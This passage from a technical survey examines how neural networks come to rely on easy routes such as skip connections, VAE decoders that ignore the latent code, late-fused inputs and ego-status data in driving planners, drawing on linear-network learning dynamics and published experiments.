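None of this amounts to a bypass, because a path of 5 to 17 blocks still contains 10 to 34 layers, and every block lies on half of all the paths. When Veit and colleagues deleted a single block from the trained network, the error hardly changed unless the block was one that reduces the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of a 15-layer network without skips reduced its accuracy to chance. But the residual blocks were not superfluous, since deleting ten of them roughly tripled the error, to about 20%, which the paper calls a slight drop in performance, and deleting twenty severely damaged performance.

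Alain and Bengio found 64 useless layers in a network where a single connection skipped all of them. In a residual network, each skip connection spans one block, so the signal can easily bypass any particular block, but only one path bypasses them all.

### A U-Net with an empty bottleneck

Longer skips are standard in the U-Net, a design for tasks whose output is an image. An encoder shrinks the image in stages down to a narrow layer called the bottleneck, and a decoder enlarges it again. At each resolution, a skip carries the encoder's features directly to the decoder. The deepest processing happens around the bottleneck, but the decoder can also use the features from the skips, which bypass it.

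Guo (2026), in *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders*, measured how much it can do from the skips alone. The main purpose of the work was to calculate, before any training, how wide a bottleneck has to be for a network to reproduce its input within a given error. With the skips closed, so that everything had to pass through the bottleneck, the calculation was good. For an error of 1%, the width that the trained networks needed was within one channel of the prediction on nine of eleven datasets. (The error here is the squared difference from the original image, as a share of the error from always outputting the average image.)

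Guo then opened the skip connections and set the bottleneck's output to zero. The median error across the same eleven datasets of small greyscale images, which included handwritten digits, clothing and medical scans, was 0.071%. The highest error, on chest X-rays for pneumonia, was 0.109%, about a ninth of the 1% target. All eleven networks therefore met the target with no information passing through their deepest layer.

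This is unsurprising given the sizes of the two routes. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, the skips carry 16 numbers per position at full resolution, 32 at half and 64 at a quarter, for a total of 21,952. The planned bottleneck holds 608 numbers, and the image has 784. Across the datasets, the skips carried between 30.5 and 80.7 times as many numbers as the planned bottleneck. Guo warns that this ratio counts raw values rather than information, since many of the values may be redundant, but the full-resolution skip alone has enough room to store the image 16 times.

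The experiment shows that the skip route is sufficient for reconstruction. The paper's heading for it, "A full U-Net bypasses the terminal bottleneck", is a stronger claim. The networks appear to have trained with the bottleneck already at zero, so the skip route was the only one they could learn to use. As with the language model trained on hypotheses alone, the result can't show whether a complete model ignores the missing part. Testing whether an ordinary U-Net bypasses its bottleneck would require training it with the bottleneck working and only then setting the bottleneck to zero.

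The task also makes the skips as useful as they can be, because the correct output is the input. A U-Net that has to outline a tumour can't succeed by copying the scan. The skips still give it sharp edges, but to decide which edges belong to the tumour, it may need information from a wider area of the scan, which only the deep layers provide.

### Posterior collapse

For variational autoencoders, there is evidence from complete models that had both routes available throughout training. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns an input $x$ into a latent code $z$, a short list of numbers meant to summarise it, and a decoder that reconstructs $x$ from the code. The encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes, and the decoder receives a random sample from it. Training maximises

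$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed one, the prior $p(z)$. The penalty makes it possible to generate new examples by drawing codes from the prior, but it also discourages the encoder from storing information about the input in the code. The penalty is zero only if the encoder outputs the prior for every input, a state called posterior collapse, in which the code is pure noise.

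In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) built a VAE for text, hoping that the code would capture a sentence's topic and style. Their decoder was a recurrent network that predicted each word from the code and the previous words. In nearly every straightforward training run, the model collapsed into an ordinary language model that predicted text well from the previous words alone.

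To see why, suppose every text is either AA or BB, with equal probability, and the code is a single binary digit that can record which. The table gives the number of bits needed, as the bits for the code plus the bits for the letters given the code.

| | Code unused | Code records the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder receives the previous letter | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Decoder receives only the code | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

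Using the code saves one bit when the decoder receives nothing else. If the decoder also receives the previous letter, it still has to guess the first letter but can infer the second from it, so using the code saves nothing.

In this example the two options tie, but in practice the code usually loses. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, write the average cost as

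$$\mathbb{E}[-\mathcal{L}(x)] \;\geq\; H(\text{data}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)\big].$$

$H(\text{data})$ is the entropy of the data, the lowest loss any model could achieve. The other term measures the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution $p(z|x)$ that the decoder implies. Real encoders use simple distributions such as Gaussians, which nearly always differ from the exact one once the code carries information. If the decoder can model the data without the code, the exact distribution is the prior, which the encoder can match perfectly, so even flawless training would leave the code unused. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decoder will model whatever it can predict locally, and only the remaining information will go into the code.

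Bowman and colleagues had instead emphasised the course of training. Early on, the code is noisy and the decoder improves faster by learning from the previous words. Once it has done so, almost no gradient reaches the encoder, so the encoder never learns to produce a useful code. This resembles gradient starvation, with the previous words playing the role of the car's speed. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Better training could overcome a slow start, but it could not make the code useful enough to offset its penalty in the loss.

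The penalty for using the latent code depends on the set-up. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) describes a model whose objective adds the loss of an autoregressive decoder (one that predicts each part from the parts before it) to the full loss of a VAE. The lowest possible total is the VAE loss plus $H(X|Z)$, the uncertainty left about the data once the code is known. Because $H(X|Z)$ can never exceed $H(X)$, the uncertainty without the code, the decoder does best by using the code, however powerful it is.

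### Is the objective at fault?

Collapse reduces the KL penalty to zero, so the penalty is an obvious possible cause. Bowman and colleagues used a common countermeasure called KL annealing, which starts training without the penalty and gradually raises it to full strength.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) defended the objective above, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. They analysed a VAE whose decoder is a linear map plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The ELBO approximates the exact likelihood of the data, and they proved that in this linear case it adds no bad stopping points to those the exact likelihood already has, so if such a model collapses, the assumed noise is the cause.

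The linear model can account for variation along each direction in the data either through the code or as noise. If $\sigma^2$ is fixed, the code helps only along directions where the data's variance exceeds $\sigma^2$. For data with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 along three directions, a noise variance of 0.5 shuts off one latent dimension, 2 shuts off two, and 5 shuts off all three. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, derive the same threshold for complete collapse, which occurs when the decoder's variance exceeds the data's largest variance along any direction.

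Deep VAEs follow this pattern only in part. Lucas and colleagues trained non-linear models with 200 latent dimensions on handwritten digits. With the noise variance fixed at 10, 89.9% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27.4% at 1 and none at 0.01. On photographs of faces the trend was less regular, with 2.5% collapsed at a variance of 1 but 32.7% at 0.1. When the model learned the variance along with its other weights, 73.8% of the dimensions still collapsed on the digits if the variance started at 10, and 23% if it started at 0.01, although the linear theory implies that learning it should solve the problem. They also found that with KL annealing, the code typically collapsed again once the KL penalty returned to full strength.

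Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, attribute posterior collapse to depth. They trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no KL penalty, with 1 to 10 hidden layers. Reconstruction of the training images improved at first and then got worse as layers were added. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can, so training must have got stuck. A VAE that reconstructs badly treats the remaining error as noise, and a high noise level shuts off latent dimensions, as in the linear model. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) looks instead at timing. It distinguishes a decoder that no longer uses the code from an encoder that no longer puts information about the input into it, since either can happen first during training. Lucas and colleagues object that collapse occurs even when the encoder matches the exact posterior.

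Much of this dispute concerns a different failure from Bowman's. In the models of Lucas and Dai, the decoder receives only the code, so training cannot bypass the code. If the code collapses completely, reconstruction fails and the poor score reveals the problem. Dai and colleagues therefore put decoders that can model the data by themselves in a separate category, which they set aside. For those decoders, the argument from description length still holds. The objective is at fault in that sense, because it measures how well the model predicts the data but does not reward using the code to make the prediction.

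### Weakening the easy route

If a network makes little use of its deep computation because it has an easier route, restricting that route should make the deep features more useful. The text VAE allows a direct test. During training, Bowman and colleagues replaced some of the previous words with a blank token (word dropout), and in the extreme case removed them all. The KL term measures how much information the code carries.

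| Model | Cost per sentence | Part due to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, previous words available | 100 | – |
| VAE, previous words available | 101 | 2 |
| Language model, no previous words | 135 | – |
| VAE, no previous words | 125 | 15 |

Without the previous words, the code carried more than seven times as much information, and the model outperformed a language model under the same restriction. But its total loss rose from 101 to 125, so its predictions were much worse than with the previous words. Even the small value of 2 depended on word dropout and KL annealing, and it fell to zero without them.

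More selective restrictions are meant to avoid that loss. Chen and colleagues give an image decoder only a small window of pixels around the one it is predicting. The decoder can fill in texture from this window, but it has to get the overall shape from the code because no small window contains it. *Learning to Drop Out* (2022) interprets the complaint that a decoder is "too powerful" as too much information flowing through it, and uses adversarial training to choose what to remove. *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs* (2019) leaves the decoder unchanged and restricts the encoder to distributions that can never equal the prior. Ignoring the code then no longer brings the KL penalty to zero, so the model is more likely to use it.

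For skip connections, the simplest restriction is to multiply each skip by a weight $\alpha$ below 1:

$$y_i = \alpha\, y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

With 54 blocks and the factor of 0.25 used earlier, the average path, weighted by its gradient, passes through about 11 blocks when $\alpha = 1$ and only about 12 when $\alpha = 0.9$. But the copy of the input that arrives along the skips alone is multiplied by 0.9 at each block, which shrinks it to 0.3% of its original strength. A mild decay therefore mainly suppresses direct copying. Looped networks don't lose the input in this way, because they take in a fresh copy on every pass. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average path grows to 18 blocks, but hardly any gradient survives along the shortest paths. Those paths made the deep network trainable, so a strong decay risks making it hard to train again.

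Highway networks, which are closely related to residual networks, learn gates that divide the signal between each block and its skip connection. Veit and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that these gates tend to send more of the signal through the skip, so training doesn't seem to favour the deeper route when it sets the balance.

A filter can instead depend on the deep features. In *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence*, Botero, Olney and colleagues (2026) train a U-Net-style decoder on radio signals and let the bottleneck control which parts of each skip get through, aiming to remove noise and interference. If the filter works as intended, the decoder can't use the skips well without an informative bottleneck. Linear probes on the frozen encoder averaged 77.7% accuracy across 15 tasks, most of them unrelated to radio. The design also includes new training losses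 and a new form of attention, so this result can't be credited to the filter.

Removing skips altogether has mixed effects. Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, trained autoencoders on one kind of image and used high reconstruction error to detect images of another kind. Their score is the probability that an unfamiliar image has a higher error than a familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding skips to a plain autoencoder raised the score from 0.686 to 0.816 when the familiar images were everyday objects and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers, but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.912 when the familiar images were clothing and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits. If skips let a network copy anything, it would reconstruct both kinds of image equally well and its score would fall towards 0.5. The networks with skips had therefore learned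 something specific to their training images, though the test doesn't show whether the bottleneck or the layers along the skips had learned it.

The main argument for keeping skips is that they make deep networks trainable and protect them against rank collapse, in which the features of different inputs become nearly identical. A skip from the latent code to later decoder layers can also strengthen the intended route by shortening the code's path to the output. But in experiments by Dai and colleagues, even autoencoders with residual blocks reconstructed their training images worse once the networks were deep enough. Bowman and colleagues fed the code to the decoder again at every word, which made little difference because the previous words were still available. However, when the researchers put extra layers between the encoder and the decoder, the model learned only if those layers had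 highway-style skips.

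## How injection depth changes what is learned first

An engineer who adds a speed input to a driving network has to choose where it joins the camera features. This choice affects which input the network learns to use first and how long it takes to start using the other. The most exact theory of this effect comes from deep linear networks, which can compute only a weighted sum of their inputs, as a single layer can. But *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) explains that their training is nonlinear, because each layer's gradient depends on the weights in the other layers, and that it changes as layers are added. Researchers can use these networks to study the effect of depth with equations simple enough to solve.

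### Two inputs and a fusion layer

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how long a linear network with two inputs goes on using only one of them. This stretch of training is the unimodal phase. Their network has $L$ layers in total. Inputs $x_A$ and $x_B$ each pass through $L_f$ layers of their own, the network adds the results, and the remaining $L - L_f$ layers process the sum:

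$$\hat{y} = W^{L}\cdots W^{L_f+1}\left(W_A^{L_f}\cdots W_A^{1}\,x_A + W_B^{L_f}\cdots W_B^{1}\,x_B\right).$$

Each $W$ is one layer's table of weights, and $\hat{y}$ is the network's prediction of the target $y$. The inputs combine in the first layer under early fusion ($L_f = 1$) and only at the output under late fusion ($L_f = L$). Training starts from small weights and minimises squared error.

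The difference between early and late fusion appears even in a two-layer linear network with scalar inputs. The late-fusion network is $\hat{y} = a_2a_1x_A + b_2b_1x_B$. The gradient for $b_1$ is proportional to $b_2$, and vice versa, so if both are zero, neither can change, however useful $x_B$ is. The early-fusion network is $\hat{y} = c\,(ax_A + bx_B)$, where the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $c$. Learning to use $x_A$ makes $c$ larger, which gives $b$ a strong gradient even if $b$ is still zero.

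The late-fusion network therefore has a saddle point where it has learned $x_A$ and both of B's weights are zero. The gradient there is zero, but the loss can still fall if the weights move in the right direction. Both designs have a saddle point at the start, where all the weights are zero. Late fusion adds two more, one where the network has learned only A and one where it has learned only B. In practice the weights are small but not exactly zero, so training passes close to such a point and slows down instead of stopping. On a plot of the loss, this appears as a long flat stretch between two drops.

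### How long the second input waits

Let $t_A$ be the time at which the network learns to use A, the input it learns first, and $t_B$ the time at which it learns to use B. Time here means the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. For the two-layer late-fusion network, Zhang and colleagues found

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{\lVert\Sigma_{yx_A}\rVert - \lVert\Sigma_{yx_B}\rVert}{\lVert\Sigma_{yx_B} - \Sigma_{yx_A}\Sigma_A^{-1}\Sigma_{AB}\rVert}.$$

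Each $\Sigma$ contains covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities vary together. $\Sigma_{yx_A}$ contains the covariances between the target and the components of A, and $\Sigma_{yx_B}$ those between the target and the components of B. $\Sigma_A$ contains the covariances among the components of A, and $\Sigma_{AB}$ those between the components of A and B. The double bars denote the length of a vector. The expression in the denominator is the covariance between B and the error that remains after the best prediction from A alone.

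The formula follows from the two phases of training. At first the predictions are close to zero, so the error is nearly the same as the target. Each branch grows exponentially from its small starting size $u_0$, at a rate equal to the norm of its input's covariance with the target. Branch A becomes useful after a time of about $\log(1/u_0)/\lVert\Sigma_{yx_A}\rVert$. By then, the logarithm of branch B's size has risen by only a fraction $\lVert\Sigma_{yx_B}\rVert/\lVert\Sigma_{yx_A}\rVert$ of the $\log(1/u_0)$ it needs. B grows the rest of the way at a new rate, which depends on the error that remains after A has learned. Dividing the time at which B becomes useful by the time at which A does gives the formula, and $\log(1/u_0)$ cancels.

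In the driving network, suppose the speed (A) has a covariance of 0.8 with the pedal, the traffic light (B) has a covariance of 0.6 with it, and each has a variance of 1. If speed and light are uncorrelated, the ratio is $1 + 0.2/0.6$, or about 1.3. If their correlation is 0.5, the ratio is 2, and at 0.7 it is 6. At 0.75, the light adds nothing to the best linear prediction from speed, and the network never learns to use it. The light's covariance with the pedal is 0.6 in all these cases, so the wait depends mainly on how much of the light's information the speed already provides. This is another example of gradient starvation, here with a waiting time that can be calculated exactly.

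The network can learn the less useful input first. Suppose the target is $y = x_A + 3x_B$, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 for $x_A$ and 1 for $x_B$. The covariances with the target are 4 for A and 3 for B, so the late-fusion network learns A first, even though B accounts for 9 of the 13 units of variance in the target. A is learned first because its values are larger, and the more available features had the same advantage in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) found a similar effect in deep image classifiers, where late fusion underused the slower-learned input, although that input typically gave higher accuracy by itself.

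Zhang and colleagues warn that a long wait can become permanent in overparameterised networks, which have more than enough weights to fit the training data. The formula suggests that this can happen when A has at least as many independent components as there are training examples. The network can then fit every training answer from A alone, including any noise in the answers. This leaves no error for B to correlate with, so the denominator is zero and the wait is infinite. The linear model of Puli and colleagues did something similar when it memorised the examples for which its cue gave the wrong answer.

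### Why shared layers shorten the wait

When the inputs combine somewhere in the middle of a deep network, the layers after fusion serve both of them. For $L_f > 2$, the time ratio becomes

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = 1 + \frac{\lVert\Sigma_{yx_A}\rVert - \lVert\Sigma_{yx_B}\rVert}{\lVert\Sigma_{yx_B} - \Sigma_{yx_A}\Sigma_A^{-1}\Sigma_{AB}\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{(L_f-2)\,I}\left(\frac{u_0}{\bar{u}}\right)^{L-L_f}.$$

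Here $u_0$ is the starting size of each layer in the branches, and $\bar{u} = \lVert\Sigma_{yx_A}\Sigma_A^{-1}\rVert^{1/L}$ is the size that the layers on A's path have reached once the network has learned A. The number $I$ accounts for how the layers grow during the first phase. With $k = \lVert\Sigma_{yx_B}\rVert/\lVert\Sigma_{yx_A}\rVert$, it is

$$I = \int_1^\infty z^{1-L}\left[1 + \left(k + (1-k)z^{L_f-2}\right)^{\frac{2}{2-L_f}}\right]^{\frac{L_f-L}{2}}dz.$$

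With fully late fusion, $I = 1/(L-2)$ and the last factor is 1, so the formula reduces to the two-layer one. Adding layers to both branches therefore makes the network slower to learn each input but leaves the ratio of the two learning times unchanged.

Earlier fusion shortens the extra wait mainly through the factor $(u_0/\bar{u})^{L-L_f}$. Since $u_0$ is much smaller than $\bar{u}$, each shared layer makes the extra wait much shorter. Learning A requires all its layers, including the shared ones, to grow from almost nothing. When B is learned, the shared layers are already at full size and pass on a strong gradient, so only B's own branch still has to grow.

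The following table applies the theory to a four-layer network with the covariances of the driving example and a correlation of 0.5 between speed and light. The branch weights start at 0.1 and the shared-layer weights at 0.14, which keeps the layers balanced as their weights grow. The times are approximate, and the time for fusion at layer 2 comes from a logarithmic version of the formula.

| Fusion layer | Time to learn the speed | Further wait for the light | Ratio |
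|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 3 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 48 | 13 | 1.28 |
| 4 (fully late) | 63 | 63 | 2.00 |

If the inputs combine in the first layer, there is no separate wait to learn the second input, because no saddle point lies between learning the two. Smaller starting weights increase the contrast between fusion depths. If the branch weights start at 0.01, fusion at layer 3 gives a ratio of 1.03, while fully late fusion still gives 2.

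Shared layers also learn faster because several paths train them at once. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) studied linear networks with switches that turn particular paths on or off for each example. The gradient for any set of weights in these networks is a sum over all the paths that pass through it, so weights on more paths learn faster, other things being equal. In one network, seven groups of inputs and seven groups of outputs were connected through the same middle layer. The weights in that layer grew larger than those on either side by a factor of $\sqrt{7}$ (about 2.6), as the theory predicted. Each input group was trained with only four of the seven output groups, but the trained network also gave correct answers for the other three.

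That result depends on a task in which every route needs the same computation, so the shared layer can learn it once. A driving network may need different processing for its image and its speed reading. In the linear theory, two inputs can both benefit from a layer that amplifies whatever it receives, but a layer trained mostly on speed may not be good at detecting traffic lights.

### Written and spoken digits

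Zhang and colleagues derived their results for linear networks and report that they extend to non-linear ones in certain settings. Earlier evidence for early fusion in non-linear networks came from Barnum, Talukder and Yue's *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2020). They noted that engineers usually processed each input extensively before combining them, whereas animal brains combine the senses almost immediately. They paired pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of people saying the same digit. Their network read the recording one moment at a time while the picture stayed available, and it could combine the two in its first layer, its second layer or the fully connected layer near the end.

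Barnum and colleagues added noise to both inputs, trained each version of the network at one noise level and tested it at many others. In the main comparison, first-layer fusion always did at least as well as fusion in the fully connected layer. It also did better than second-layer fusion, except when the sound was far noisier than in training. The researchers thought this suggested that immediate fusion encourages a network to use both inputs. The advantage was less consistent at other training noise levels. In three of the four additional settings they show, first-layer fusion beat fully connected fusion only when the sound was fairly clear, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1.

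This study measured accuracy under noise, not which input the network learned first. The versions differed in layer type as well as fusion layer. The version with fusion in the fully connected layer used convolutional layers for the picture and recurrent layers for the sound, while the first-layer version used layers that were both convolutional and recurrent. Barnum and colleagues also chose the main noise levels so that sound and picture would contribute about equally. In the linear theory, a network learns two inputs with similar covariances at nearly the same time at any fusion depth, so some of the benefit probably came from another source, such as comparing sound and picture in detail.

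### A task that favours late fusion

Zhang and colleagues also describe a task in which late fusion works better. The target is $y = x_A + \mathrm{XOR}(x_B)$, where $x_A$ is a single number and $x_B$ is a pair of values, each either 1 or −1. XOR (exclusive or) depends on whether the two values differ. Neither value alone predicts the XOR term, so $x_B$ has zero covariance with the target and a linear network cannot learn this term. The networks in this test therefore had two layers with ReLU units.

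The late-fusion networks always learned the task. Their hidden units formed four perpendicular features of $x_B$, one for each combination of values. The early-fusion networks did not form these features consistently, and some failed to learn the task. These failures occurred when $x_A$ had a large variance, because training got stuck in a local minimum where the network used $x_A$ and ignored $x_B$.

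This is likely because every hidden unit in an early-fusion network receives both inputs. A ReLU unit that computes XOR has to switch on for one combination of values and off for the others. If the unit also receives a large $x_A$, then $x_A$ largely determines when it switches and hides the pattern in $x_B$. In a late-fusion network, the units that process $x_B$ receive no other input.

This test resembles driving more closely than the linear theory does, because speed is a single number with a simple relation to the pedals, while recognising a traffic light takes several non-linear steps. The result suggests that an engineer who injects speed early should keep its values on a similar scale to the image's. However, the networks had only two layers, and the target depended equally on both inputs whatever their correlation, so $x_A$ was not a shortcut cue. The test shows that early fusion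 can interfere with a difficult computation, which is a separate risk from the long wait under late fusion.

### A side input with a short branch

In all of these linear networks, A and B pass through the same number of layers before they meet. Side information injected late usually has a much shorter branch than the main input, as the speed does in the driving network. A small example shows how much this matters. Let the network's output be

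$$f = w\,s + a^3x,$$

where $s$ is the side information and $x$ is the signal that the backbone is meant to extract. The backbone has three layers, each with its own weight. These weights start out equal and receive equal gradients, so they all keep the same value $a$. The target is $x$ itself, so the ideal network has $w = 0$ and $a = 1$. Both signals have a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho = 0.9$. Training starts at $w = 0$ and $a = 0.1$ and minimises half the mean squared error in very small steps:

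$$\frac{da}{dt} = a^2\,(1 - a^3 - \rho w), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \rho\,(1 - a^3) - w.$$

At the start, $w$ grows at a rate of 0.9 and $a$ at a rate of 0.01. The backbone is slow because the gradient for each of its weights is multiplied by the other two, which are both small. Within a few time units, $w$ settles near 0.9. By then, the side route alone has removed 81% of the squared error, and the backbone's training signal has fallen to $1 - \rho^2$, or 19% of its initial value.

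The side route increases the time $a$ takes to reach 0.5 from about 8 time units to about 39. For most of that time, the network looks well trained. After 20 time units, its squared error is 81% lower than at the start, but $a^3$ is only 0.006. The backbone therefore supplies less than a hundredth of the signal it should, and setting the speed to zero at that point would leave almost no output.

The delay depends strongly on the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, $a$ reaches 0.5 after about 10.5 time units, hardly later than without the side route. With a correlation of 0.99, it takes about 366 time units, and with a correlation of 1, $a$ never reaches 0.5. Dividing the first equation by the second in this last case gives $da/dw = a^2$, so $1/a = 10 - w$. The error reaches zero when $w$ is just below 1, and $a$ stops at 0.11.

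For any correlation below 1, the backbone eventually takes over, because only $x$ can remove the remaining error. In this linear example, late injection alone therefore only delays the backbone's takeover. A permanent bypass needs a second condition, such as a perfect correlation, an early end to training or enough spare weights to memorise the exceptions.

The short branch also reverses the order of learning. The covariance with the target is 1 for $x$ and 0.9 for $s$, so the theory of Zhang and colleagues would predict that if both had three-layer branches and the starting weights were small enough, the network would learn $x$ first, leaving no error for $s$ to explain. In the example, the network learns $s$ first, though $s$ is the worse predictor, because the side route has no other layers that need to grow.

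### The same input before the shared layers

Now let the speed enter at the first layer, so that both signals pass through the two layers above it:

$$f = c^2\,(v\,s + a\,x).$$

Each shared layer has weight $c$. Training starts at $v = 0$ and $a = c = 0.1$, and everything else stays the same. The table compares the designs by the backbone signal's coefficient in the output, which is $a^3$ with late injection and $c^2a$ with early injection. The ideal coefficient is 1, and the 0.125 in the first column corresponds to $a = 0.5$ in the previous example.

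| | Time until the coefficient reaches 0.125 | Time until it reaches 0.9 | Final coefficient if the correlation is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side information | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Late injection | 39 | about 60 | 0.001 |
| Early injection | 7 | about 25 | 0.54 |

With early injection, the backbone signal reaches the first level slightly sooner than without side information. This faster learning helps train the shared layers, and $x$ benefits as soon as they grow. With late injection, faster learning removes the training signal without improving any layer that $x$ needs.

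With early injection, the network still uses the speed. After about 9 time units the coefficients are roughly 0.6 for $x$ and 0.4 for $s$. The network then takes a long time to shift the rest of the weight to $x$, because the two signals are nearly interchangeable in the training data. If they are perfectly correlated, the shift never finishes, and the network ends with a roughly even split. A driver program trained this way would still make mistakes when the speed and the traffic light conflict, but its backbone would already carry the useful signal, which further training on such cases could strengthen.

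The advantage is likely to be smaller in a real backbone. In the example, both signals pass through the same weights, so strengthening the route for one also strengthens it for the other. A wide network can use some of its units for the speed and leave the rest untrained. Skip connections make this easier because they can carry the speed from the first layer to the last almost unchanged. An input injected early into a residual network may therefore still have a short route to the output.

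### Step size and starting weights

These calculations assume very small training steps, and larger steps can change which path dominates. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied linear networks in which several paths carry the same input to the output. With small steps, one path dominates. If the paths have different depths, it is the shallowest one, as in the example above. With larger steps, the signal later spreads back to the other paths.

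The reason is sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around a solution. Gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. At a sharper solution, each step overshoots and the weights keep oscillating. Kim and Lee proved that when all paths have the same depth $L > 2$, dividing the signal equally among $H$ paths instead of sending it all through one multiplies the sharpness by $H^{2/L-1}$. For two paths of 20 layers, this lowers the sharpness by 46%. When the steps are too large for the solution that uses one path, the oscillations move signal from the dominant path to the others until the solution is flat enough for gradient descent to settle. Kim and Lee saw the same shift in a small non-linear network, and in linear networks whose two paths differed in depth (three, five or seven layers).

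This might suggest that an engineer could avoid a bypass by training with larger steps. Kim and Lee's formula for paths of unequal depth implies the opposite when the side route is very short. A path of depth $L_h$ that carries a share $\sigma_h$ of the signal contributes

$$L_h\,\sigma_h^{\,2-2/L_h}$$

to the sharpness. For a side route with a single layer, this is always 1, however much of the signal it carries. For the three-layer backbone it is $3\sigma^{4/3}$, which rises from 0 when the backbone does nothing to 3 when it does everything. In the example with perfect correlation, the complete bypass therefore has a sharpness of 1, and the solution that relies only on the backbone has a sharpness of 4. With step sizes between 0.5 and 2, gradient descent can settle at the bypass but not at the intended solution.

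A side module with two layers gives nearly the same result, because the flattest solution leaves seven-eighths of the signal in the side route. Kim and Lee's results are compatible with this, since the shortest path in their experiments had three layers. Large steps help when the competing routes are all fairly deep, but they don't remove the advantage of an input that joins one or two layers before the output.

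The starting weights matter at least as much. The backbone learns slowly in these examples because its weights start at 0.1, which reduces the signal to a thousandth over three layers. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* showed that for a special class of starting weights, even very deep linear networks learn only slightly later than shallow ones, and the delay does not grow with depth. In the example with perfect correlation and late injection, starting $a$ at 0.7 instead of 0.1 raises the backbone's final share of the output from 0.1% to about 70%.

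Temporarily impairing one path can have the reverse effect. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) trained linear networks with two paths of equal depth and impaired one of them early in training. The other path learned more of the shared feature, and this effect grew stronger as depth increased from 2 to 13 layers. The two paths' contributions had to add up to a fixed total, so whatever one path learned left less for the other to learn. By the same reasoning, a backbone that can already recognise traffic lights when the speed input is added should be much harder to bypass than one that starts from random weights.

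## Where side information enters driving and robot models

The linear theory supports combining inputs early. Some driving researchers conclude the opposite and blame early fusion for planners that rely on the car's own speed and underuse its camera images. Robot researchers must also choose how early to inject an arm's joint angles, and one study found that injecting them late was no better than leaving them out.

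### A planner without cameras

Many driving networks plan a path instead of operating the pedals directly. UniAD and VAD, two leading planners from 2023, combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid of features laid out like a map of the car's surroundings. Later layers use the grid to find other vehicles and road markings, and a planning module outputs the car's positions over the next three seconds. The side information is the car's motion data, usually called ego status, which includes speed, acceleration and yaw angle (the direction the car faces).

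Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, compared these planners with a small network that received only the motion data and a command such as "turn left". The test used nuScenes, a collection of 20-second recordings of real drives, and the main score was the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's. The network without cameras had an error of 0.35 metres. The errors of the camera-based planners, in metres, depended on where they received the motion data:

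| Planner | No motion data | In the BEV stage only | In the BEV stage and the planning module |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| VAD | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| BEV-Planner | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

BEV-Planner is a simple camera-based planner that Li and colleagues built for comparison. No camera-based planner beat the network without cameras, and the closest scores came from planners with motion data in the planning module. Even a rule of continuing straight ahead at the current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than the errors of UniAD and VAD with cameras alone.

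The middle column describes motion data that enters while the model is building its bird's-eye view, before planning. Papers usually specified only whether the planning module received motion data. UniAD and VAD both produce their bird's-eye view with a module called BEVFormer, which adds motion data to its queries, the vectors that collect image features for each cell of the bird's-eye grid. This addition hardly affects perception, since BEVFormer's detection score was 51.7 with motion data and 51.5 without, but it reduced UniAD's planning error by 36% and VAD's by 42%.

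To find out how much VAD used its cameras when it had motion data at both points, Li and colleagues replaced every image with a blank. The network could no longer detect any vehicles or road markings, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Li and colleagues describe planning as largely unaffected, which is true of the average error, but the share of planned paths that hit something within three seconds nearly doubled, from 0.67% to 1.21% (about 34 to about 62 of the 5,119 test cases), so the cameras still mattered in a small number of dangerous moments. A version of VAD trained without motion data relied on its cameras much more, and blanking the images raised its error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres.

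Motion data also made BEV-Planner's training loss fall much faster. The bird's-eye-view features of the version with motion data concentrated on the area immediately around the car, often behind it, while those of the version without it concentrated on the road ahead. Li and colleagues concluded that the version with motion data had learned almost nothing useful from the images, but they based this on pictures of the features, not on probes.

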